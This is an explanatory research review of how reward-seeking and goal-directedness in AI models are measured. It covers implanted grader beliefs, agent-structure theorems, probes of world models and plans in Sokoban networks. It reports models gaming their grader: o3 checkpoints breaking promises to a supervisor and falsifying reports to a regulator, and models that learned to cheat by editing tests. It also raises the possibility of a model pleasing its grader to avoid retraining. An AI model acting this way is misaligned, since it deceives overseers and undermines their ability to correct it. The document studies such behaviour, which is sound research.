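A model can be called reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray text indicating that a grader was rewarding even numbers. It answered 4. But putting such claims in a prompt is an unreliable way to measure reward-seeking, because a capable model may not believe them, or may recognise the test and answer as it thinks the testers would like.

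Højmark and colleagues instead put the beliefs into the model by further training, as they explain in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They described a fictional world in which, for example, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer the longer for-loops. A language model turned each party's preferences into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents in which the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the measure was

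grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops)

If the rates were 90% and 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. The documents never showed an AI system acting on anyone's preferences, so the models had no such behaviour to copy.

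In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preferences, so the researchers could not tell which party a model was trying to please. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. The researchers solved this problem by giving the two parties conflicting preferences.

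To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader, which is plausible because the training did move the gaps towards users. The result also shows that the test is easier to interpret when comparing models than when assessing a single model.

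They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of programming style, six pairs of parties and both directions. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, and the evidence was mixed on two of the others.

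In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its assignment only by using that tool. This time the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
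|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Its behaviour changed most when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention this kind of cheating, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

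### What the experiment shows about mechanism

Højmark and colleagues changed what the models had learned about the grader to test whether the models used that information. They made this change by training on text rather than by editing a known internal state. A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises would have broken them at the same rate whatever the documents said about the grader. The 78-point difference is therefore evidence that the late checkpoint's choices depend on what it has learned about the grader. Nobody could have established this by watching the checkpoint only in situations where the grader's criteria matched what the developers wanted.

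The experiment does not show how the dependence works. The model might reason about its score each time, or training might have given it a general tendency to favour anything it associates with graders. In separate tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30–32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, because the model can act on a belief without mentioning it. The gap also does not show that the model has a separable goal, world model and planner.

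Training on the documents also creates a new model, though the conclusions are about the original. Højmark and colleagues assume that the training changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks. A gap of zero may mean that the model does not care about the grader, or that it did not recall the documents during the task. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. The method may also stop working on models that can detect implanted beliefs.

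A positive gap also leaves open why the model wants the grader's approval. It might want approval for its own sake, or to prevent further training from changing its other goals. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives, because both lead the model to do what it thinks the grader rewards while the grader is in charge. A further experiment could try to separate them by convincing the model that the grader will still score its answers but that the scores will no longer affect anything. Of the two, only a model that wanted approval for its own sake would still have a reason to please the grader.

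## When robust behaviour requires internal structure

Adding loops to a maze can defeat a wall-follower but not a depth-first searcher. If we also add locked doors, moving walls and rivals, fewer kinds of mechanism will still succeed. Perhaps only systems with a goal, a world model and a planner would.

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Researchers now call this the agent structure problem, and the forum page *Agent-Structure Problem* lists the main attempts to answer it. Garrabrant thought the question was too vague to answer as stated and doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the answer was both yes and useful. For example, defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the answer yes by definition.

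A lookup table seems to be a counterexample, but Garrabrant replied that something had to fill in the table, and that doing so might be impossible without an agent-like architecture. A longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. A wasp that repeats a fixed routine would satisfy this version because natural selection shaped the routine. I think this version is easier to believe but much less useful for examining a trained network, because the training algorithm that searched for the network's settings could satisfy it even if nothing inside the network does.

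### Steering distant parts of the world

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks for a theorem. It would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, then it very likely contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system becomes larger or optimises harder. Thomas Kwa wrote down this version and offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof.

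Distance matters because a system that controls something far away has to allow for everything that could interfere along the way. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a thermostat that could keep a room at the right temperature even while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it. An ordinary thermostat could not do this, because it would have to anticipate attacks and find new responses to them, and it is hard to see how any system could do so without predicting the effects of its actions.

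Wentworth describes the conclusion in terms of the information that passes between the parts. The search process receives any of a fairly broad range of problems and returns a plan. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Apart from random noise, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, no other information should pass between these parts and the rest of the system. The search doesn't have to try every action in turn.

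Wentworth gives no credit to theorems that only show that a system behaves as if it had a model or a utility function. A solution must also allow for environments with hidden features, since real environments have many. The bar for a disproof is higher than for a proof. No general procedure can work out from a program's code what it will do in every case, and someone might use this to disprove the claim for arbitrary programs. That would not be enough, because a proof only has to cover a realistic class of agents and environments.

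### Altair's sketch of a theorem

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) sets out the form such a theorem might take. At each step, the environment sends the policy an observation and the policy returns an action. We run every policy in a class of policies in every environment in a class of environments. After T steps, we give each policy a single score for its performance across all the environments. We then discard policies that score more than ε below the ideal or take more than L bits to describe.

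The hoped-for result is a function f such that every remaining policy π satisfies

A(π) ≥ f(T, ε, L)

where A(π) is the policy's degree of agent structure, perhaps 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. The bound should approach 1 as the policies run for longer, the performance gap shrinks and the length limit tightens. Someone who knew a network's size, running time and performance could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. Setting f to 0 everywhere also satisfies the inequality, so the work lies in finding a larger f.

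Each condition excludes something that the others might let through.

| Condition | What it excludes | What could pass this condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Varied environments | Wall-following, which solves only mazes without loops | A table with a row for every situation |
| High performance over a long time | Policies that start well by luck | The same table |
| Short description | The table | Wall-following, which takes a few lines of code |

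The length limit excludes the table, which needs a row for every sequence of observations and so grows exponentially with the number of steps. But very short programs perform badly, so Altair requires the limit L to be at least the length of some policy that is an agent.

A short program that reproduces a table's behaviour need not be an agent either. A program that calculates products has more structure than a multiplication table, but it contains no goal. The theorem would have to rely on the variety of the environments to show that a compact structure includes a world model, a planner and a represented goal.

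Altair accepts that the sketch is not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. Nobody has said how to calculate A, which environments belong in the class, or what makes part of a program a planning module. Description length depends on the programming language, as it did in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The observer also chooses the performance measure, and Altair notes that a policy may score well on one utility function while trying to increase a similar one. A proved version might therefore show that a system represents a goal without showing which goal, a distinction that matters in cases like CoinRun.

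### Two halves of the conjecture

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* splits the claim that behavioural goal-directedness implies mechanistic goal-directedness into two sets of conjectures, one about competence and one about the goal. The first set is that a system which tends to achieve its goal contains explicit optimisation, that an efficient one applies a lot of it, and that a reliable one has a robust mechanism for it. The second is that a system which appears to have a simple goal represents that goal explicitly, and that if the goal generalises as we would like, the system represents it in high-level concepts.

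These conjectures depend on "certain assumptions", such as complicated goals and diverse environments. The main uncertainty in the essay is how much optimisation a system can store as heuristics, which would let it act well without working anything out at the time. A similar doubt applies to the second half, because a simple goal may be easier to represent but also easier to approximate with rules of thumb. An apparently simple goal is therefore ambiguous evidence.

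Separating the halves also helps in reading the existing theorems. They are all about knowledge of the environment, which is closer to the first half, and none shows that a system represents a goal.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, published in 1970, is an influential attempt to prove that control requires a model. It is usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, where a regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady.

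Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, with one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby interpret this list of responses as a model. But the response can be the same in every state. For example, a regulator can keep a mouse in a room by always locking the door, whatever the mouse does. This constant response would count as a model of the mouse.

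The theorem therefore does not show that the regulator has an internal part, and in some cases it does not show that the regulator has any information about the environment. *Agent-Structure Problem* lists a generalisation that Alfred Harwood published in January 2025. To meet Wentworth's standard, any generalisation must show something about the regulator's internal structure, because a list of responses is only a policy.

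### General agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result by assuming that the agent can pursue many goals. The agent receives a goal along with its observations, and the goal may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully, that the environment's rules do not change, and that every state is reachable from every other.

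Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem is that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, for every such transition, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The table applies the formula to the mouse on the icy floor, which goes the way it chose with probability 0.75.

| Longest goal, n | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error in P̂ |
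|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on very long goals must have learned the environment accurately. But the bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.0015, which is more than P, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

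The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose the mouse can press a red or a blue button before making ten attempts to go right, returning to the middle after each. Pressing red commits it to the goal of moving right at most r times, and pressing blue to the goal of moving right more than r times. If r is 7, red succeeds with probability 0.47 and blue with probability 0.53, so a mouse that chooses perfectly presses blue. If r is 8, the probabilities are 0.76 and 0.24, so it presses red.

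An experimenter who sees the mouse switch between 7 and 8 can work out that the floor obeys the mouse between about 74% and 84% of the time. With 100 attempts, the same method narrows the range to about 74–75%. Mistakes make this estimate only slightly less precise. A mouse with a failure rate of 0.1 might press red when r is 7, since 0.47 is just over 90% of 0.53, but it could not press the wrong button when r is 6 or 8.

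The bets have to span several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state. If such a mouse wants to be on the right, it chooses right whether that choice takes it there 55% or 95% of the time.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In practice, the method may therefore only need agents that are competent on average, at least in an environment this small.

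### Information in the policy, not a part of the mechanism

The theorem holds for every mechanism, which limits what it can show about any particular one. Suppose a table lists the best button for every goal and history the mouse might face. The table meets the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could recover the figure of 0.75 from the row where the best button changes from blue to red. Yet no entry stores that figure, and looking up a button doesn't involve using it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

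"World model" here means information from which someone could predict the effects of actions. In that sense the result is substantial, because it rules out general agents that have learned nothing accurate about their environment. Since the network's internal activity produces the policy, the network must contain this information in some form. But the information could be spread over the network's responses to thousands of different goals, with no single component that a researcher could remove or edit.

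The theorem doesn't show that an agent represents a goal, because the goal is an input. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which recovers a world model from a policy and a goal, with planning, which produces a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. An observer who has only the policy lacks both the world model and the goal. The agents in the theorem are also easy to give new goals, but only because the definition requires them to accept a goal as an instruction.

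Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a similar result for changes of environment, showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. Adapting to these shifts takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose a bell rings whenever a door is open. A mouse can learn that pressing a lever leads to an open door and a ringing bell, and can use this to reach any goal in the room without knowing whether the door sets off the bell or the bell opens the door. If someone removes the bell, only a mouse that knows the direction of cause can tell what the lever will now do. Bellot and colleagues' bounds concern an observer who lacks this kind of evidence from different environments. Richens and Everitt's result also concerns what an agent must have learned, not how the agent stores it.

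The 2025 theorem falls short of Wentworth's standard because it assumes a fully observable environment and its conclusion is about the policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the first problem. The second would remain even if the theorem covered every realistic environment.

### Trees, ants and tangled planners

Flint's tree recovers from the loss of a branch or even its trunk, without a separable part that plans its growth. The tree is not a counterexample to Wentworth's version, because it mostly controls its own body and the soil around it. An ant colony is a harder case for that version, since it can find a short route to food a long way from the nest. Ants leave scent as they walk, and a shorter route gathers scent faster because ants complete it sooner. More ants then follow that route, though no ant compares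 the routes. Neither the scent nor the traffic is a component with a clear interface, even if we call the scent a world model and the traffic a search.

Commenters on Wentworth's post suggested other counterexamples. A black hole draws distant matter into a small region but contains no planner. A pathogen can steer a whole population into coughing. One reply was that a pathogen that doesn't evolve is not robust, because people become immune or invent vaccines. If it does evolve, natural selection is doing the steering. Selection has something like a world model, because organisms' DNA is adapted to their surroundings, but it finds new designs by trying them out, without predicting how well they will work.

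Wentworth expected many counterexamples to expose a gap in the wording but leave the basic claim standing. That is reasonable for the black hole. But if we tighten the premise to exclude each awkward case, it may end up describing agents, and the theorem would then be true for the same reason as Garrabrant's trivial version.

Flint, replying to the same post, gives a more constructive example. A factory sends out robots that follow simple rules, and each day it copies the ones that collected the most of some resource. Like natural selection, this improves the robots slowly without a clear model or plan. The factory could improve them faster by training a network on video of the robots to predict how well a new design would do, then searching for designs that are predicted to do well. It would then have a world model and a search process, acquired because its owner wanted faster results.

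The argument from robust behaviour to internal structure may therefore need a premise about efficiency. Flint also describes a planner that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly adjusts it. In each round it samples several possible world models, scores each against the evidence, and changes the plan a little for each one, giving the best-scoring models the most influence. It should eventually reach the same plan as an agent that first works out its overall beliefs, but it never stores those beliefs and generally needs more computation. A commenter doubted that this fully mixes modelling with planning, since scoring a model is still a separate step. Flint's main point still holds, because success alone does not force a system to keep modelling and planning separate. Flint suggests it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient version does keep them separate.

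### Are language models tables of shallow circuits?

An argument published in March 2026 against the link between capability and agent structure is based on language models. The models of early 2026 were not the relentless optimisers that someone in 2019 might have expected such capable systems to be. They often tried one strategy after another instead of building a better plan from the details of a failed attempt. Their cheating seemed opportunistic, and they made little effort to hide it.

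The proposed explanation is that a language model resembles a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits. Each circuit does a short calculation whose output other circuits can use. The network stores far more circuits than it has neurons by having circuits share neurons. No circuit is deep enough to search through a world model. A longer calculation has to pass through the text the model writes, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is estimated to carry only about 10 bits.

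Such a model could pass a generous length limit. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 16 trillion bits, enough for 16 billion heuristics of 1,000 bits each, though not for the 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings in Block's conversation table. Altair's limit would have to be much smaller than a modern network to exclude a very large collection of stored heuristics.

Critics replied that the token bottleneck is much less severe than the argument suggests. When a language model processes a new token, its attention mechanism can read the internal results of earlier layers at all previous positions in the text. A decision made in an early layer can therefore influence later layers at the next position without appearing in the text. I think this reply is correct about the memory available, but a limit on depth remains. A chain of such influences can only move up through the model's layers, of which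 there are about a hundred, and it has to go through a written token to start again from the bottom.

Another reply was that people also have small short-term memories and rely heavily on heuristics, yet make long plans. The argument's author answered that a person can keep much more in mind from one thought to the next than a single token holds. Others pointed out that shallow steps can combine into almost any program, just as simple logic gates make up a computer. Even if every circuit is shallow, a model that writes thousands of tokens might carry out a search that none of its circuits could do alone. The planning would then happen across the whole process of writing and rereading, and a researcher who examined one step at a time could miss it.

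### What varied training selects for

Theorems about every possible mechanism don't show which ones training is likely to produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for studying this, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues want such measurements to provide a way to test the informal arguments people now use to explain why traits spread.

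One hypothesis to test, from *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward. Seeking reward can work in every environment, while many other strategies work in only one. Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same environment, a strategy that works only there has 1,000 chances to earn reward and be reinforced. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 environments, each such strategy has only 10 chances, while reward-seeking still has 1,000. Reward-seeking could then become the model's main strategy even if the model rarely used it at first.

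*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. In it, the less likely an AI is to reason about reward before training, the more varied the training has to be for that reasoning to dominate. The minimum variety needed, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, is close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability requires roughly the same proportional increase in variety.

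A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait that the grader ignores. If 60% of those answers happen to earn a reward, compared with 40% of the others, and training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the trait's new share is

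(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

In the paper's simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common, and traits negatively correlated with it became rarer. A trait that no action showed at the start could not spread, however useful it might have been. The paper also looks at traits in a network's internal activity, so the same equation could in principle track an internal representation as well as a habit of behaviour.

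Varied training need not produce a represented goal. Arithmetic is useful in many environments, and a model can get better at it without having reward as a goal. A model that finds out what each new grader rewards, and then does it, comes closer to having a goal, but it could still do this with stored habits.

The evidence from real models is also mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It did not find the increase in reward-seeking that they had found in o3. The two models differ in many ways, so this does not show whether the variety of training environments explains the different results. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some in a few environments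 and some in many, and compare how much each copy's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

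## What examining the insides of trained networks has found

Researchers who look for beliefs, plans or goals inside a network usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's internal activity. The probe may be computing the fact itself rather than reading it from the network, so researchers compare it with a similar probe trained on the network's raw input. To test whether the network uses the information, they change the internal activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

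In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes and interventions on a network trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Nobody gave the network the state of the board, but probes could read what was on each square from the network's activity. When the researchers altered that activity so that a probe's reading for a square changed from black to white, the network's moves fit a board with a white disc on that square.

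Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects these methods with two philosophical accounts of what an internal state represents. On the first account, a state represents whatever it carries information about, and probes provide evidence of what that information is. On the second, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, which interventions help to show. Many philosophers think a full theory needs both.

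Even a successful intervention only tests a guess the researcher already had. To find out whether a method would reveal a goal nobody suspected, someone has to train a known goal into a network and give the network to people who don't know the goal.

The researcher's categories may also be wrong. Othello networks represent the board square by square, as a person might. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a network whose representation followed the explicit constraints of its task instead of the individual cells. A researcher who probed only for the contents of cells could have missed that representation.

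### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the model's position and the goal, and instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one step at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like.

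The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the starting position with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. An agent with a habit of going right, like the one in CoinRun, would probably have failed this test.

In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the others were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress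 in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions.

These results cover only grids that the model could see in full. In a version with hidden squares, the model backtracked needlessly and walked into walls, so the researchers left that version for later work.

### Comparing mistakes with the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues looked for a map of the grid inside the model. They recorded the model's activity just before and just after its written reasoning, and trained a probe to identify what was in a square from that activity and the square's coordinates. The probe was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity, was right for 39.1% on those grids.

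The decoded maps were blurred. The probe found most goals and agents but also marked neighbouring squares, and it often missed walls. Even on the largest grids, the position the probe rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true one. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the activity by then encoded more about the next move.

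The researchers then found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. The table shows how the figures varied with wall density, where 1.0 is a maze with no loops.

| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
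| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This would be useful to know, because behaviour alone often can't separate the two. But many mistakes would also look correct on an arbitrary wrong map. When the goal is diagonally across an open grid, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a map that put the goal in a random diagonal direction would make about half of all mistaken moves look correct. The 88.4% for fairly open grids is well above this, but the average of 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes would look correct on a map with random errors.

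The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map at most densities, so the model must have had information that the probe missed. The researchers tried to allow for the blurring by considering several likely positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions makes any move more likely to count as correct.

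Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time from activity recorded after the reasoning, and 41.5% of the time from activity recorded before it. From the earlier activity, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but a probe can beat that by repeating a likely direction, because routes often contain straight stretches.

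### Transplanting activity between grids

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. They paired 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. The model moved correctly on both grids in each pair, but no single move was correct for both. They then ran the model on one grid after copying in some of its internal activity from the other grid's run.

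Copying a single layer's activity between grids never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it when the researchers did so at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. When both grids called for the same move, copying activity between them left the move unchanged all 144 times.

The researchers take this to mean that the relevant information is spread across the layers, which is plausible. But the successful interventions are too broad to show that the model uses the map the probe found. Copying every layer at the text of the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer copies an almost complete decision. The failures are inconclusive too, because changing one layer may leave the model able to recover the original position from activity elsewhere.

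The evidence is strongest for something like beliefs, since the activity contains approximate information about where the agent and the goal are. There is good evidence that the model plans its next move, but only weak evidence that it plans further ahead. None of this shows that the model represents reaching the goal square as its goal, because a model would also need to know where that square is in order to avoid it. An experimenter could keep the grid the same, change the instruction from "reach the goal square" to "avoid it", and look for differences in the activity. If transplanting the activity that differs from one case into the other reversed the model's moves but left its map unchanged, that would be much better evidence of a represented goal.

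A network can behave poorly even when it has an accurate internal map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network that has and uses such a map, although its behaviour suggests an incoherent one. The network represents two states similarly if they allow the same next actions, which limits the harm when it confuses them. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), linear probes could detect from a language model's activity whether an action in a plan was valid, and they worked best from the middle layers onwards.

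### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Interventions have worked much better on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of network that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the puzzle board, with 32 channels in each of three layers. Each channel holds one number for every square, and the network updates its memory three times before each move. It learned from rewards for solving puzzles, without a built-in world model or planning procedure. It solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move, which suggests that it might be planning.

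Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it and from which side the player would next enter it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Each probe on the network used just the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so it could do little to compute a route itself.

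Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plans. They made 200 puzzles in which the player had a short and a long route, and 200 in which a box did. Without interference, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of its puzzles and the box in 80.6%. With random patterns of a similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

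### When prediction and control come apart

Bush and colleagues made simple puzzles for these interventions, while Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Taufeeque and colleagues say that a network causally represents a plan if a simple probe can read the plan from the network's activity, and if changing that activity changes the network's actions to match. The table shows how four probes did on each requirement. An F1 score of 100 means that a probe found every case and raised no false alarms.

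| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Three of these probes were much better at prediction than at control. Prediction alone would have made the network's information about its next box seem almost as important as its information about directions. The box probe's 49.3% success rate understates its control, because the network often did not follow interventions that would have made the puzzle impossible. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an intervention as successful if it worked for any alternative direction that avoided an obvious dead end.

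When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually replaced the inferior plan with a better one. It therefore recovers from disturbances to its plan, much as Flint's square-root program recovers when someone overwrites its estimate.

Looking inside the network also explained why the player sometimes walks in circles before touching any box, although each step loses 0.1 points. The network seems to do this to gain time to plan. The decoded plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removes about 75% of the early circles. On a behavioural measure, the circling would look like a failure to pursue the goal.

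### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 mark routes. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means the network will push a box right from there. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Earlier probes gave poorer control partly because they relied not only on the route channels but also on some of the others, which merely vary with the plan.

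The network builds a route in several steps:

1. It marks the first few squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these marks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

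The connections in step 2 contain part of a world model, because they reflect where a box will be after each push. The researchers tested this account by making these connections 1.4 times as strong. The network could then maintain longer routes, and it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

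Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser, a network that learned to run its own search. They treat the values in the route channels as a learned measure of how good each push is. This measure differs from the training reward, which penalised every step, because the route channels do not represent a route's length. The network usually takes shorter routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this finding to make it take the longer of two routes.

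How well the network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as search and as an explicit objective. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later account describes competing routes, but the outcome depends partly on which route forms first. The network also has no obvious part that specifies "boxes on targets" and could be swapped for another goal. Its preference for targets seems to lie in the connections that start routes there, which are also part of the planning process. The Sokoban studies therefore provide strong evidence of an internal plan and good evidence of a partial world model, but they do not show that the network has a separable goal.

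### Classifiers for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They compare policies chosen at random with policies that are nearly optimal for randomly chosen rewards. A policy π is goal-directed to the extent that the second process is more likely to produce it:

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random choice)

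These probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate how likely each process is to have produced a policy. If both processes are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to random rewards, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Another version tests whether the rewards were sparse, meaning that only a few states had any. Sparse rewards should require policies to look further ahead.

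The researchers adapted this idea to the internal activity of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on mathematics problems by scoring their predictions of every token, which stood in for frequent rewards. They trained others by scoring only one or ten random tokens from each text, which stood in for sparse rewards. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their internal activity. It could still do so when the researchers trained the models on a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-token models between the one-token and every-token models.

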